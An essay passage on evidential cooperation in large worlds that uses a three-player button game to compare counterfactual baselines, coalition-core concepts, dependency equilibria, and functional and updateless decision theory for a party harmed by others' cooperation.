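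The players' interests might also be wholly opposed. Suppose that *i*'s and *j*'s buttons each took $2 from *k* instead of $1, and that *k*'s own button cost it $2. The game would then be zero-sum between *k* and the pair, so any outcome better for *k* would be worse for them. In all these cases *k* should keep its money, and a counterfactual that led it to cooperate would be a bad one. A repair of the usual procedure has to change *k*'s choice in Finnveden's game but not in these cases.

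Refusing can be right even where there is a joint gain, if *k* has too little influence over the pair. Pressing costs *k* $1 for certain, and is worthwhile only if it makes payment sufficiently more likely. *i* and *j* clearly resemble each other, since their positions are mirror images, but *k*'s position differs from both. DiGiovanni suggests that agents may be much more correlated with those who share their values. That would give *k* a further reason to doubt its influence if the pair have more in common with each other than with *k*. CLR adds that people whose priorities partly oppose everyone else's may think about cooperation more often, and so may come across ECL sooner and be more strongly drawn to it. If *k* is considering the deal for such reasons, its decision to press may be only weak evidence about whether *i* and *j* have decided to pay.

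## Choosing what the others do if one party refuses

In the button game, *k* refuses to help under both the all-refuse and the others-unchanged baselines. Finnveden suggests that *k* might help if it concluded that *i* and *j* will cooperate with each other whatever it does, but that its own help is evidence that they will send it money. It would then expect to lose $1.50 if it helps and $2 if it refuses.

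### Assuming that the pair carries on

This reasoning relies on a *pair-continues baseline*: if *k* refuses, *i* and *j* still press their buttons for each other, but they pay *k* nothing. The baseline treats the pair's two decisions differently. It holds their pressing fixed, as the others-unchanged baseline does, but lets their payment depend on *k*'s choice, as the all-refuse baseline does. For the deal in which the pair send *k* $1.50 in total, and with full influence over whatever isn't held fixed, the three baselines compare as follows:

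| Baseline | *k* follows the deal | *k* refuses | Gain from following |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-refuse | −$1.50 | $0 | −$1.50 |
| Others-unchanged | −$1.50 | −$0.50 | −$1 |
| Pair-continues | −$1.50 | −$2 | $0.50 |

With partial influence *c* and a total payment of *t*, *k*'s expected gain under the all-refuse baseline was *c* × (*t* − 2) − 1, where 2 is the harm from the pair's buttons. Under the pair-continues baseline, *k* suffers that harm whatever it does, so its expected gain is *c* × *t* − 1, where *c* is now its influence over the payment alone. For a payment of $1.50, *k* should help if *c* is above two thirds. Its expected gain now rises with its influence, as it would in an ordinary deal.

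The new baseline also does not change *k*'s choice in the cases where refusing was right. With full influence, *k* presses its button only if the payment exceeds the cost of pressing, and the pair will pay at most the $2 they gain from it. So *k* presses if pressing costs it $1 or $1.80 and refuses if it costs $3. In the zero-sum version, pressing costs *k* exactly $2, so no payment leaves everyone better off. If *k* has no button, it has nothing to offer in return for a payment.

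Finnveden offers the idea tentatively. He doesn't know how to express it in an abstract algorithm. Without knowing anything about her own position, an agent can ask what would happen if nobody cooperated, but the pair-continues baseline refers to a particular pair in a particular game. In a game with ten parties, someone has to work out which of them would carry on without the one who refuses, and with whom. Finnveden also doesn't know whether *k* could reasonably believe that the pair would continue, which depends on how closely *k*'s decision is tied to each of theirs.

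### The same choice in the theory of coalitions

Game theorists met this difficulty long before anyone wrote about acausal cooperation. The classical theory of cooperative games, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, gives each group of players a single number, the amount it can earn by acting together. That works only if the amount doesn't depend on what everyone else does. Thrall and Lucas (1963), in *N‐person games in partition function form*, generalised the theory by letting a group's earnings depend on how all the players divide into groups. If each group in the button game does what is best for its members in total, the possibilities are:

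| Who acts together | Earnings of each group |
|---|---|
| Nobody | *i* $0, *j* $0, *k* $0 |
| *i* and *j* | the pair $4, *k* −$2 |
| *i* and *k* | the two of them $0, *j* $0 |
| *j* and *k* | the two of them $0, *i* $0 |
| All three | $3 |

(If *k* teams up with only one of the others, its button moves a dollar from one member of the team to the other. The team neither gains nor loses by pressing it, and the table assumes that it doesn't.)

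A player acting alone counts as a group of one. On its own, *k* gets $0 in the first row but −$2 in the second, so what *k* can get by refusing depends on what *i* and *j* do next, which the table doesn't specify.

The *core* is the set of outcomes that no group of players can improve on for all its members by acting on its own. Whether a group can do better alone depends on what the players outside it do, so finding the core requires an assumption about their behavior. In *The core of an economy with multilateral environmental externalities*, Chander and Tulkens study this problem for pollution that crosses borders, where the gains some countries can get from a treaty among themselves depend on how the other countries behave.

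The theory also assumes that any group can coordinate if all its members would gain. Agents who can't communicate need enough influence over one another to do this. In the button game, *i* and *j* have enough influence over each other, and the calculations below assume that all three players do.

### Four assumptions about the remaining players

Hart and Kurz (1983), in *Endogenous Formation of Coalitions*, studied several notions of stability for groups. Three of them correspond to simple assumptions about the players left behind:

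- *Alpha*: they do whatever is worst for those who left.
- *Gamma*: they split up, and each acts for itself.
- *Delta*: they stay together and act as a group.

Abe (2019), in *Stable Coalition Structures*, explains gamma and delta through a game in which each player names the group it wants to belong to. Under gamma, a group forms only if every player in it has named it. Under delta, players who name the same group stay together even if other members of that group named a different one. For example, if *i* and *j* name the group of all three players and *k* names only itself, all three end up alone under gamma, while *i* and *j* form a pair under delta.

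In *The Core in the Presence of Externalities* (2002), the economist László Kóczy proposes a fourth assumption, that the remaining players face a smaller version of the same problem and solve it the same way. If the smaller game has a core, they end up in it. He calls the resulting set of stable outcomes for the full game the *recursive core*.

Whichever assumption one makes, *i* and *j* can earn $4 without *k*, because the worst that *k* can do to them is to leave its button alone. All three together can earn only $3, so *k* must end up with −$1 or less in any stable outcome. The assumptions differ over what *k* can get by refusing:

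| Assumption | If *k* refuses, *i* and *j* | *k* then gets | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | press, to hurt *k* | −$2 | *k* between −$2 and −$1 |
| Gamma | don't press | $0 | none |
| Delta | press, as a group | −$2 | *k* between −$2 and −$1 |
| Recursive | press, because both gain | −$2 | *k* between −$2 and −$1 |

Under gamma, the pair want $4 and *k* wants at least $0, so the core is empty. Gamma is the all-refuse baseline in another form and fails for the same reason. Under the other three assumptions, *k* will accept −$2 or more, and the core is the same under all three. In that core, all three players press, *k* gets between −$2 and −$1, and *i* and *j* share the rest. *i* and *j* must each get at least as much as *k* loses, because otherwise the one who got less would do better to leave with *k* and earn $0 between them.

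The deal in which *i* and *j* get $2.25 each and *k* gets −$1.50 is in the middle of this range. The equal split of $1 each is unstable under all four assumptions because it gives the pair $2 rather than $4.

Kóczy, in *The Core of a Partition Function Game*, also mentions a status quo approach, which assumes that the remaining players don't react and so resembles the others-unchanged baseline. He rejects this approach as inconsistent with the reason for using a partition function, which is often to model how groups affect one another.

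### Where the assumptions come apart

Alpha, delta and the recursive assumption give the same answer for the button game because pressing is both the worst thing *i* and *j* can do to *k* and the best thing they can do for themselves. Small changes to the game make their answers differ.

Suppose *i* had a second button that cost it $1, took $5 from *k* and helped nobody. Under alpha, *k* would have to allow for *i* pressing it out of spite, so *k* could expect −$7 if it refused. A deal in which *k* pressed its own button and also sent *i* $4 would then count as stable, leaving *i* with $7, *j* with $3 and *k* with −$7. Under the recursive assumption, the second button makes no difference, because *i* has no reason to press it once *k* has refused.

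Treutlein doubts that alpha suits ECL because it allows threats against anyone who leaves. Chander (2010), in *Cores of games with positive externalities*, makes the related objection that alpha lets too many outcomes count as stable. In a market with two firms, either could drive the other's profit to zero, so any division of the largest joint profit is in the core as long as neither firm makes a loss.

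Chander prefers gamma, under which the remaining players stop cooperating but don't try to hurt whoever left. His argument concerns *positive externalities*, where a group's cooperation benefits those outside it. He discusses an example from the economist Eric Maskin in which any two of three players can produce a public good. All three together earn 24. Two together earn 12, 13 or 14, depending on which two they are, and the third gets 9 for doing nothing. If nobody cooperates, all three get nothing.

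Under delta, each player could leave and collect 9, so the three would want 27 between them, more than the 24 available, and the core would be empty. Under gamma, a player who leaves gets nothing, which removes the benefit of free-riding, and an equal split of 8 each is stable.

The button game has *negative externalities*, since the pair's cooperation harms *k*. Gamma has the opposite effect here and makes refusing more attractive, because *k*'s refusal would then end the harm. Gamma therefore leaves the button game without a stable outcome, just as delta leaves Maskin's game without one.

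Chander also gives a reason why the remaining players might actually split up. In his model, the players can try again in each period until some group forms. If the gamma core isn't empty, there is an equilibrium in which the other two don't cooperate when one player leaves, so all three eventually form a group. This reasoning doesn't apply to *i* and *j*, who have no later round to wait for and can't see whether *k* has refused. Even if they could bring *k* back by waiting, its participation would add at most $1 to the $4 they can get without it.

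Delta predicts the right response in the button game but can go wrong when the remaining players lack mutual influence. In Finnveden's earlier example with Alice, Bob and Carol, influence runs only one way within each pair, so no two of them can make a deal without the third. If Carol drops out, delta still has Alice and Bob pay each other, since that is best for the two of them in total, whereas gamma gives the right answer.

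The recursive assumption is right in both games, provided one counts only deals that the remaining players have enough influence to sustain. *i* and *j* still have a deal worth making if *k* refuses, but Alice and Bob have no such deal if Carol refuses.

The choice of assumption affects *k* even when a deal is possible under gamma. Suppose *i*'s and *j*'s buttons each take only 25 cents from *k*. The three can then earn $4.50 together, and the pair still want $4. Under gamma, *k* gets between $0 and 50 cents. Under the other assumptions, it may lose as much as 50 cents, because that is what it would lose if the pair went ahead without it. Dropping gamma therefore lets *k* reach agreements that would otherwise fail, but weakens its position in agreements that would have succeeded anyway.

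### Treutlein's harmed third player

Treutlein arrives at the same difficulty from bargaining theory, with a three-player game in which players 1 and 2 each have a goal of their own and also share a common goal. Player 3 benefits when they pursue their own goals and gets nothing from the common one. It has only one sensible option, which brings it 5 and does nothing for the others. The main outcomes are:

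| What players 1 and 2 do | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue their own goals | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Compromise with each other | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Compromise with everyone | 6 | 6 | 17 |

The first row is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, an outcome in which no player can do better by changing only its own action. The third row is better for everyone than the first, so the usual procedure would lead to a deal there. But players 1 and 2 can get 8 each by leaving player 3 out, which leaves player 3 ten units worse off than in the equilibrium.

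Treutlein asks which outcomes are stable if players outside a group revert to what they would do in the Nash equilibrium. This assumption has the same effect as gamma. Player 3 can then count on 15 by refusing, and players 1 and 2 can count on 8 each by dealing with each other. But player 3 gets at most 10 in any outcome that players 1 and 2 couldn't both improve on by themselves. It gets 10 if player 1 pursues its own goal while player 2 works for the common one. No feasible outcome satisfies all three players, so the core is empty.

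This game has the same structure as Finnveden's. Treutlein takes it as strong evidence against measuring gains relative to the Nash equilibrium, and suggests instead a disagreement point that accounts for harmful deals the others might make among themselves.

The replacement comes from a result by Treutlein, who lets outsiders form any groups they like and agree on any compromise that is Pareto-optimal for the group. A player thinking of leaving must assume the worst of these compromises. Outsiders may therefore harm a player as a side effect of helping each other, but not as a goal in itself. Treutlein proves that the core is then never empty if utilities are additively separable.

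In the three-player example, players 1 and 2 contribute nothing to player 3 if they compromise with each other. Player 3 can therefore count only on the 5 it provides for itself, and the outcome (8, 8, 5) becomes stable. Players 1 and 2 cannot both get more than 8, and neither can get 8 by leaving with player 3. In the button game, *k* should expect −$2 if it refuses under this rule, the same as under the pair-continues baseline.

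### Why the core is no longer empty

The proof uses a theorem that the economist Herbert Scarf published in 1967, and a simple case shows why it works. Suppose there are three players, and each pair could secure certain payoffs for its two members. Suppose also that every player divides its effort equally between what it would do in each of its two pairs (the model lets players mix their options in this way).

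Player 1 then gets half of what each of its pairs, with player 2 and with player 3, would do for it. The half of their effort that players 2 and 3 spend on their own pair also affects player 1. When player 1 worked out what it could secure in each of its pairs, it assumed the worst compromise the outsider might make, and what players 2 and 3 do in their own pair can't be worse for it than that. The three parts therefore add up to at least the payoff player 1 could secure in a pair. The same is true of the other two players, so all three together can match what the pairs could secure.

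If outsiders instead revert to the Nash equilibrium, the argument fails at the last step. Player 1 would have expected the others to play their equilibrium strategies, but players 2 and 3, acting as a pair, might harm player 1 more than those strategies would. A harmed party is in this position, which explains why the core can be empty when one ignores the deals that others might make.

Treutlein assumes the worst case separately for each outsider and each player that outsider affects. Two outsiders' worst compromises might belong to different groupings of the players, so they might never happen together. This pessimism makes it harder for groups to break away, which makes the core larger. It may also lead a harmed party to expect more harm than the others would ever do to it.

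The guarantee also depends on additive separability. For games in general, the core can be empty even under alpha, the assumption most favourable to stability. Treutlein leaves open what happens if some agents' values are not additively separable.

### A third player who contributes little

A deal can also be unstable when nobody is harmed. In another of Treutlein's games, each of three players gets 3 if all pursue their own goals. Players 1 and 2 can get 5 each by compromising with each other, while player 3 still gets 3. Players 1 and 2 could also do a lot for player 3, but player 3 can do very little for them.

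The *Nash bargaining solution* is the outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains over the disagreement point. With a disagreement point of 3 each, it gives players 1 and 2 about 4.33 each and player 3 about 5.67. Player 3 gains the most yet contributes nothing to the others. Players 1 and 2 each get 0.67 less than they would from a compromise between just the two of them, so they would do better to leave player 3 out.

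Player 3 gets 3 if it refuses, whether or not the others cooperate without it, so the choice of baseline makes no difference to it here. The outcome (5, 5, 3) is stable even if outsiders revert to the Nash equilibrium, and the bargaining solution fails only because it gives player 3 too much. One can tell the two problems apart by comparing what a party gets when the rest cooperate without it with what it gets when nobody cooperates. In this game, player 3 gets 3 in both cases, but in the earlier game, player 3 gets 5 when the others cooperate without it and 15 when nobody cooperates.

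### Solving the smaller game first

The recursive assumption goes some way towards answering Finnveden's first doubt, about whether the repair can be stated as a general algorithm. Kóczy (2009), in *Stationary Consistent Equilibrium Coalition Structures Constitute the Recursive Core*, defines the recursive core in steps:

1. In a game with one player, the core is simply what that player gets.
2. For a larger game, take any group that might leave and fix how its members would organise themselves.
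3. Treat the remaining players as a smaller game, with the departed group's arrangement as part of their circumstances, and find its core.
4. The group has a good reason to leave only if all its members would do better under every outcome in that smaller core. If the smaller core is empty, they must do better under every possible response.
5. The outcomes that no group has a good reason to leave form the core of the larger game.

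If *k* leaves the button game, the two remaining players can earn $4 together and nothing apart, so they press their buttons. The rule therefore gives the pair-continues baseline without anyone having to name the pair in advance. In a game that starts with only two players, the one who remains has nobody to cooperate with, so the rule gives the all-refuse baseline. It also gives the all-refuse baseline for Alice, Bob and Carol, again counting only the deals that influence can sustain, and for the button game if *i* and *j* have too little influence over each other to make a deal.

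Finnveden's procedure could use the same rule. Each party would compare a joint policy with what the procedure recommends to the others when that party is left out, rather than with a world in which everyone pursues their own values. The agents would then reason about the remaining parties just as they reason about themselves. Kóczy counts this consistency in favour of his definition and finds that it makes the core less sensitive to assumptions about behaviour.

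One of his examples, with eight players, shows the advantage. Players 4 to 8 could earn 100 if players 1, 2 and 3 stayed apart. An older optimistic approach lets groups act on that hope, so someone always wants to leave and no outcome is stable. But players 1, 2 and 3 earn 1 by joining together and nothing apart, so they will join. Once the other players take this into account, some outcomes are stable even for optimists.

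The idea that subgroups would cooperate without the refusing party also fits ECL. CLR argues that agents gain little by including as many value systems as possible in a compromise, since each additional one takes some of the attention the others would have received. It recommends cooperating mainly with value systems one knows well. Agents who follow that advice are unlikely to drop a good deal with each other because a third party stays out.

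But the rule doesn't always give a prediction. In Maskin's public good game, any player who leaves can expect the other two to cooperate, because those two would earn nothing apart. Each player therefore wants at least 9 to stay, but the three can't get 27 in total, so the recursive core is empty. If a fourth party's refusal would leave these three to themselves, the rule doesn't predict what they would do, and the fourth party has to allow for every possible response, including foolish ones. Maskin's game also shows a drawback of the rule when it does give a prediction. A party that benefits from the others' cooperation will expect to go on benefiting after it refuses, so it has less reason to contribute than under the all-refuse baseline.

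The rule also takes even more calculation than the search for harmed parties, because each group that might leave creates a smaller game, which contains smaller games of its own.

The more serious difficulty is circularity. Kóczy's definition avoids it because each step leads to a game with fewer players, until only one is left. But the definition treats the departing group's choice as settled before the others respond. In the bargaining process he uses to support it, groups leave the game one after another as they reach agreements, and the remaining players continue without them. ECL has no such order of events. *i* and *j* have to predict whether *k* will help while *k* is predicting whether they will pay, and neither prediction can be made first.

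*k* also can't simply remove itself and ask what *i* and *j* would do, because if the three reason alike, *k*'s refusal is evidence about how the others reason and may change how likely *k* thinks they are to cooperate with each other. To solve the smaller game, *k* needs to know how much influence *i* and *j* would have over one another given that *k* has refused. Treutlein found that agents could not settle this kind of probability before making any choices. The recursive rule can identify the deal that *i* and *j* would want to make without *k*, but it can't show that they remain just as likely to make it once *k* takes its refusal as evidence.

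## Writing the chosen counterfactual into a decision theory

The deal is still that all three press their buttons and *i* and *j* each send *k* 75 cents, which leaves *i* and *j* with $2.25 each and *k* with −$1.50. *k* will accept if it believes that refusing would cost it the payment but would not stop *i* and *j* from pressing. Decision theories differ in whether they can express this belief and whether they give *k* any reason to hold it.

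### Beliefs under which choices go together

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn wanted an equilibrium concept that, unlike Nash equilibrium, could make it rational to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In *Dependency Equilibria* (2007), he therefore lets a player's beliefs about the others vary with the action she is considering. In a later paper with Radzvilas and Rothfus, also called *Dependency Equilibria*, he keeps the usual assumption that players' choices don't causally affect each other, but allows one player's choice to be evidence about another's.

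A *dependency equilibrium* is a joint belief, which gives a probability to every combination of the players' actions. Each action that a player might actually choose must give her at least as high an expected payoff as any other action. The expected payoff of each action is calculated from the joint belief's probabilities for the others' actions, conditional on her choosing that action.

Treutlein adopts this concept for ECL because the older ones leave out the evidence that a player's choice provides about the others' actions. Even a *correlated equilibrium*, which allows the players' actions to be correlated, holds the others' actions fixed when a player considers changing her own. Treutlein also notes that Spohn traces the dependence to earlier causal contact between the players, whereas in ECL it comes from the similarity of their reasoning and their situations.

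The test can't be applied directly when a player is certain not to take some action *a*. The probability that the others do *b* given that she does *a* is the probability of *a* and *b* together divided by the probability of *a*, which is zero in this case. Spohn's solution is to take a sequence of joint beliefs that give every action positive probability and converge to the belief in question, and then use the limit of the expected payoffs.

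In the twins' game, for example, suppose that both twins are certain to cooperate. To calculate what a twin would expect if she defected, we can give a small probability *e* to both defecting and the rest to both cooperating. A twin then expects $1,000 given that she defects and $1,000,000 given that she cooperates, however small *e* becomes, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. If we instead gave the small probabilities to one twin defecting alone, a twin would expect $1,001,000 given that she defects, and would prefer to defect. Mutual cooperation still counts as an equilibrium, because the definition requires only that some sequence of probabilities supports it.

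The treatment of these zero-probability actions can change which outcomes count as equilibria. In *Dependency equilibria*, Portakal and Windisch (2024) analyse a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets −2 if both cooperate and −5 if both defect, while a lone cooperator gets −10 and a lone defector −1. Their definition allows sequences of numbers that aren't genuine probabilities, and it counts even the two outcomes with a lone cooperator as equilibria. Spohn's definition excludes those two outcomes, because a player who expects −10 from cooperating would get at least −5 by defecting.

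*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) avoids the sequence by adding a "conditional completion" to the joint belief. This is an explicit list of what each player thinks the others would do if she took an action she is certain not to take. *k*'s counterfactual in the button game is one entry in such a list.

### One fallback for everybody

Treutlein proves a *folk theorem* for dependency equilibria, which is the usual name for a result showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. The theorem uses a *fallback*, which assigns each player an action or a random mix of actions. A proposed deal is a dependency equilibrium if, for some fallback, no player could get more than the deal gives her by choosing freely while all the others play their part in the fallback.

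The proof constructs the supporting belief by giving the deal a probability of (*r* − 1)/*r* and the fallback most or all of the remaining 1/*r*, then letting *r* grow. A player who departs from the deal must then conclude that the others are playing the fallback, which was chosen so that she can't gain by departing. So any deal at least as good for everyone as some Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. Spohn proved this for two players, and Treutlein extends it to any number of players, who may be uncertain about each other's values.

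The only Nash equilibrium of the button game is for nobody to press or pay, since doing either costs a player money. All three players do better under the equal split, in which everyone finishes with $1, so by the theorem it is a dependency equilibrium. But *i* and *j* can improve on this split by leaving *k* out. The theorem supports the split with a belief under which *j* does nothing if *i* presses without paying *k*, although *i* has good reason to think that *j* would do the same as *i*.

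The deal that gives *k* −$1.50 is harder to support. If the fallback is that nobody cooperates, *k* refuses because it can get $0 by doing so. If the fallback is that *i* and *j* press for each other and pay nothing, *k* gets only −$2 by refusing, but now *i* has a reason to depart, because *j* would press anyway and *i* could get $3 by not pressing, which is more than $2.25. Every other fallback without randomness fails too, because *k* can get at least −$1 by refusing unless both *i* and *j* press in the fallback, and if both do, each of them can get at least $3 by not pressing.

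A random fallback barely works. Suppose that in the fallback *i* and *j* each press with probability *q*, and *k* never presses. If *k* refuses the deal, it can expect −2*q* dollars, so *q* must be at least 3/4 for the deal to be at least as good for *k*. But *i* can expect 3*q* dollars by keeping its money and leaving its button alone, so *q* can be at most 3/4 if *i* is to have no reason to do that. At exactly 3/4, the theorem supports the deal, and all three players are indifferent between following it and departing from it.

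A larger payment can work. If the pair send *k* a total of *t* dollars, with each paying half, *q* has to lie between (3 − *t*)/2 and 1 − *t*/6, which is possible only when *t* is at least $1.50. Payments between $1 and $2 would suit all three, but the theorem leaves out those below $1.50.

These limits arise because the theorem uses the same fallback whoever departs. *k* has to believe that *i* and *j* would probably press without *k*, so *i* also has to believe that *j* would probably press without *i*. Nobody in the game has grounds for the second belief, since *i* and *j* each expect the other to make the same choice they do.

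### Two joint beliefs for the button game

The definition of a dependency equilibrium doesn't require a common fallback. The others may do one thing if *k* departs and something else if *i* does. To keep the calculation short, let *i* and *j* each choose between pressing and paying, pressing without paying, and doing nothing, and let *k* choose between pressing and doing nothing. The following joint belief supports the deal:

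| Combination of actions | Probability | *i* | *j* | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows the deal | 1 − *e* − *e*² | $2.25 | $2.25 | −$1.50 |
| *i* and *j* press without paying, *k* does nothing | *e* | $2 | $2 | −$2 |
| Nobody does anything | *e*² | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If *i* presses and pays, everyone is following the deal, and *i* gets $2.25. If *i* presses without paying, only the second row fits, and *i* gets $2. If *i* does nothing, only the third row fits, and *i* gets $0. So *i* follows the deal, and *j* does too, for the same reasons.

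If *k* presses, it gets −$1.50. If it does nothing, either the second or the third row could be true, but the second is 1/*e* times as likely as the third. With *e* at 1%, *k* expects about −$1.98 from doing nothing, and this approaches −$2 as *e* shrinks. Pressing is better, so the deal is a dependency equilibrium.

If we swap the two small probabilities, the pair cooperating alone has probability *e*² and nobody cooperating has probability *e*. Nothing changes for *i* and *j*, because each of their actions still fits only one row. But *k* now thinks that if it refuses, the others are almost certainly not cooperating either. With *e* at 1%, it expects to lose only about 2 cents by refusing, so it refuses.

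*k*'s choice therefore depends on the relative likelihood of two very unlikely events. It will press if, given its own refusal, the pair cooperating without it is more than three times as likely as nobody cooperating. Evidential decision theory determines *k*'s choice once these probabilities are given, but doesn't supply them. Neither an agent who holds the first belief and helps nor one who holds the second and refuses is making a mistake in evidential reasoning.

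The worst that *i* and *j* can do to *k* is press without paying, so *k* always gets at least −$2 by doing nothing. No joint belief can therefore lead *k* to press for a total payment of less than $1.

Treutlein's definition also assumes that all the players share one joint belief. He considers this too strong unless something brings their beliefs together, such as repeated dealings or each player simulating the others. In the button game, *i* and *j* act the same under both beliefs as long as they expect *k* to press. But if they suspect that *k* holds the second belief, they have no reason to pay, and *k*'s refusal then leaves *k* with −$2.

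Specifying which players' choices can depend on each other does not single out the belief that supports the deal. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) studies a version of Spohn's concept that specifies these dependencies with a graph, in which points are players and lines show which dependencies to take into account. If a line joined *i* and *j* but none led to *k*, *k*'s choice would be no evidence about the others', and *k* would save its dollar by refusing. Adding lines from *k* to *i* and *j* would allow the belief that supports the deal, but it would also allow the other belief. This is because *i* makes a single choice that covers both whether to press and whether to pay, and a line between *i* and *k* doesn't show which of the two goes with *k*'s decision.

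### What the shared algorithm would output

Functional decision theory seems to let us settle the counterfactual without first choosing probabilities, because the agent imagines her decision procedure giving a different output. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* supposes that the theory's proponents want it to recommend cooperating with a near-twin as well as with an exact one. The players in the button game are less alike than near-twins, because *k* faces a different decision from *i* and *j*.

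Suppose nevertheless that all three run the same algorithm. It takes a player's role as its input and returns an action, so it works like a table with three entries. Under the deal, the entries for *i* and *j* are to press and pay, and the entry for *k* is to press. If *k* considers refusing, it has to imagine a different table, and two candidates stand out:

- *Only the entry for* k *changes.* *i* and *j* still press and pay. This is the others-unchanged baseline, under which *k* refuses.
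- *The whole algorithm changes to one that never cooperates.* *i* and *j* then don't press for each other either. This is the all-refuse baseline, under which *k* also refuses.

*k* would help only if it imagined that refusing would change its own entry in the table and stop *i* and *j* from paying, but that *i* and *j* would still press. Functional decision theory doesn't rule this out. If the algorithm first worked out the deal between *i* and *j* and then decided whether to trade with *k*, *k* could see itself as settling only the second step. But an algorithm with the same outputs might work out all three entries at once, and refusing would then seem to change all of them. *k*'s choice would therefore depend on how the calculation was organised, and functional decision theory already lacks a settled rule for when two procedures count as the same.

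The answer may also depend on what *k* knows. *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game* describes two players who each choose A or B and receive 10 each if both choose A, and nothing otherwise. The first player will in fact choose A. If the second player knows only that they will both choose the same option, she treats the first player's choice as varying with her own. If she knows instead that the first player will choose A, she treats that choice as fixed. The first player is the same in both cases. The post concludes that counterfactuals of this kind are more about the chooser's state of knowledge than about the physical situation.

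*k* might use this to justify the counterfactual it needs. It can work out fairly easily that *i* and *j* gain by pressing for each other whatever *k* does, and then treat their pressing as fixed. Whether they will also pay depends on what they expect from *k*, so *k* can still treat the payment as varying with its own choice. On this view, *k* helps only if it stops reasoning at this point. If it thinks further and becomes sure that they will pay, it can treat the payment as fixed too, and it then does better by refusing.

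### Choosing before knowing one's role

Updateless choice is another way to treat the three players alike. Each player acts on the policy it would have chosen before learning whether it would be *i*, *j* or *k*. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* suggests that this strengthens the case for cooperation because it makes many interactions more symmetric. In the button game, it replaces three different decisions with one that all the players share.

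If each role is equally likely, an agent's average payoff is a third of the total, which is highest when all three press. So all three should adopt the policy that everyone presses. The agent who turns out to be *k* can no longer hope that its refusal will stop the other two, because it isn't choosing from *k*'s position.

The policy also gives sensible results when *k*'s button costs more. Pressing it gives the other two players $2 between them, so it raises the average payoff whenever it costs *k* less than $2. If it cost $3, the average would be about 33 cents with *k* pressing and 67 cents without, so an updateless *k* would not press it.

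The average doesn't determine compensation, though, because payments move money between the roles without changing the total. A policy that pays *k* nothing has the same average as one that splits everything equally. An updateless *k* that had committed to the first policy would not ask for payment and would finish with −$3, a dollar worse than if it refused. Agents who disliked risk would choose the equal split in advance. Either way, the calculation assumes that a dollar is worth the same in every role. Distant civilisations with different values have no such common unit and would have to agree on one before taking an average.

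CLR illustrates the appeal of updateless compromise with the example of two brothers sharing a pizza, one of whom is hungrier and likes pizza more. If they had agreed on a rule before either knew which brother that would be, they might have chosen to give the hungrier one more. The less hungry brother could now honour the agreement they would have made.

CLR doubts that this works for cooperation with distant agents, because the parties may never actually have been equally ignorant. An agent could go back to when it first understood updateless choice, but it would already have had values then, and some notion of whether others tend to share them. It could go back further and imagine not knowing even the logical facts about which values are easy to help. CLR calls this the extreme view and doesn't claim to understand what it would involve. Agents might also choose different starting points,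 and then their policies would no longer match.

The button game shows how much disagreement this could cause. If an agent thinks it will be *k* with probability *p*, and *k* receives no payment, the agent's average payoff is 3 − 6*p* dollars if everyone presses and 2 − 4*p* dollars if only the pair do. When *p* is below one half, it is best for everyone to press. When *p* is above one half, both averages are negative, so it is best for nobody to press. An agent who expects to be *k* therefore wants nobody to press, both before and after it learns that it is *k*.

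CLR's objection that people who expect to lose won't commit applies even early on, because someone who has hardly thought about the matter will already have a rough idea of whether their values stand to gain. CLR also doubts that people could keep such a commitment once they learned they were on the losing side. It concedes only that, if someone concludes after more thought that committing earlier would have been rational, it may be reasonable to act as though they had committed.

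### Letting the others respond

Several writers have tried to extend Hofstadter's superrationality to asymmetric games by changing what a player assumes about the others' responses. In *Superrationality in arbitrary games* (Kosoy, 2015), players choose rules for responding to each other instead of choosing actions directly. When a player considers a different rule, she holds the others' rules fixed, but their actions may change because their rules respond to what she does.

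In the prisoner's dilemma, the rule Kosoy has in mind is to cooperate if the other player does, and otherwise to cooperate only with a tiny probability. Without that tiny probability, two players could get stuck, each waiting for the other to cooperate. Two players with this rule end up cooperating, and neither gains by switching to always defecting, because the other would then defect too. But two players who always defect can't gain by switching either. Kosoy rules out that solution with a stability test, which assumes that players occasionally make mistakes but much less often make the mistakes that would hurt them more.

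Response rules can express the dependence that *k* needs. Suppose *i* and *j* each press if the other does and each pay 75 cents if *k* presses, while *k* presses if both of them pay. Each rule includes a tiny chance of cooperating anyway, so that the players don't get stuck. If *k* switches to never pressing, *i* and *j* keep pressing for each other but stop paying, and *k*'s payoff falls from −$1.50 to −$2. If *i* keeps its 75 cents, *k* stops pressing, and *i*'s payoff falls from $2.25 to $2.

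*i* and *j* might instead follow a rule of pressing only if everyone else cooperates. *k* would then refuse, so *i* and *j* would too, and all three would get $0. *i* and *j* are better off with the first pair of rules, which gives them a reason to make their pressing independent of *k*. It is unknown whether Kosoy's stability test would select those rules. She applies it only to the prisoner's dilemma, and even there she believes the result but doesn't prove it. She also leaves open whether the method leads to Pareto-efficient outcomes in general. Her players can also read each other's programs, which distant civilisations cannot do.

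Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass make the weaker assumption that players are *translucent*. A player may believe that if she changed her mind, the others would get some hint of it and might respond, but she needn't expect any particular response. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny 2017) discusses the corresponding solution concept, minimax rationalizability. This concept rules out an action only if its best possible outcome is worse than the worst possible outcome of some other action, then repeats the test on the remaining actions.

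This rules out nothing in the button game. Pressing brings *k* at best −$1, if nobody else does anything, and refusing can bring it as little as −$2. For *i*, doing nothing guarantees $0, but pressing could bring $3, or $2.25 if *i* also pays. So *k* may help or refuse, depending on how it thinks the others would respond.

Fourny's own proposal is much stricter. He assumes that players predict each other correctly in every possible world, so if one had chosen differently, the others would have foreseen it. To find the equilibrium, he calculates the most that each player can guarantee herself, eliminates every outcome that gives some player less than that, and repeats this with the remaining outcomes until at most one is left. The result agrees with Hofstadter's on symmetric games.

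With three options each for *i* and *j* and two for *k*, the button game has 18 possible outcomes. The elimination goes as follows:

| Round | *i* and *j* can each guarantee | *k* can guarantee | Outcomes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | −$2 | 9 |
| 2 | $1.25 | −$2 | 5 |
| 3 | $2 | −$1.50 | 1 |

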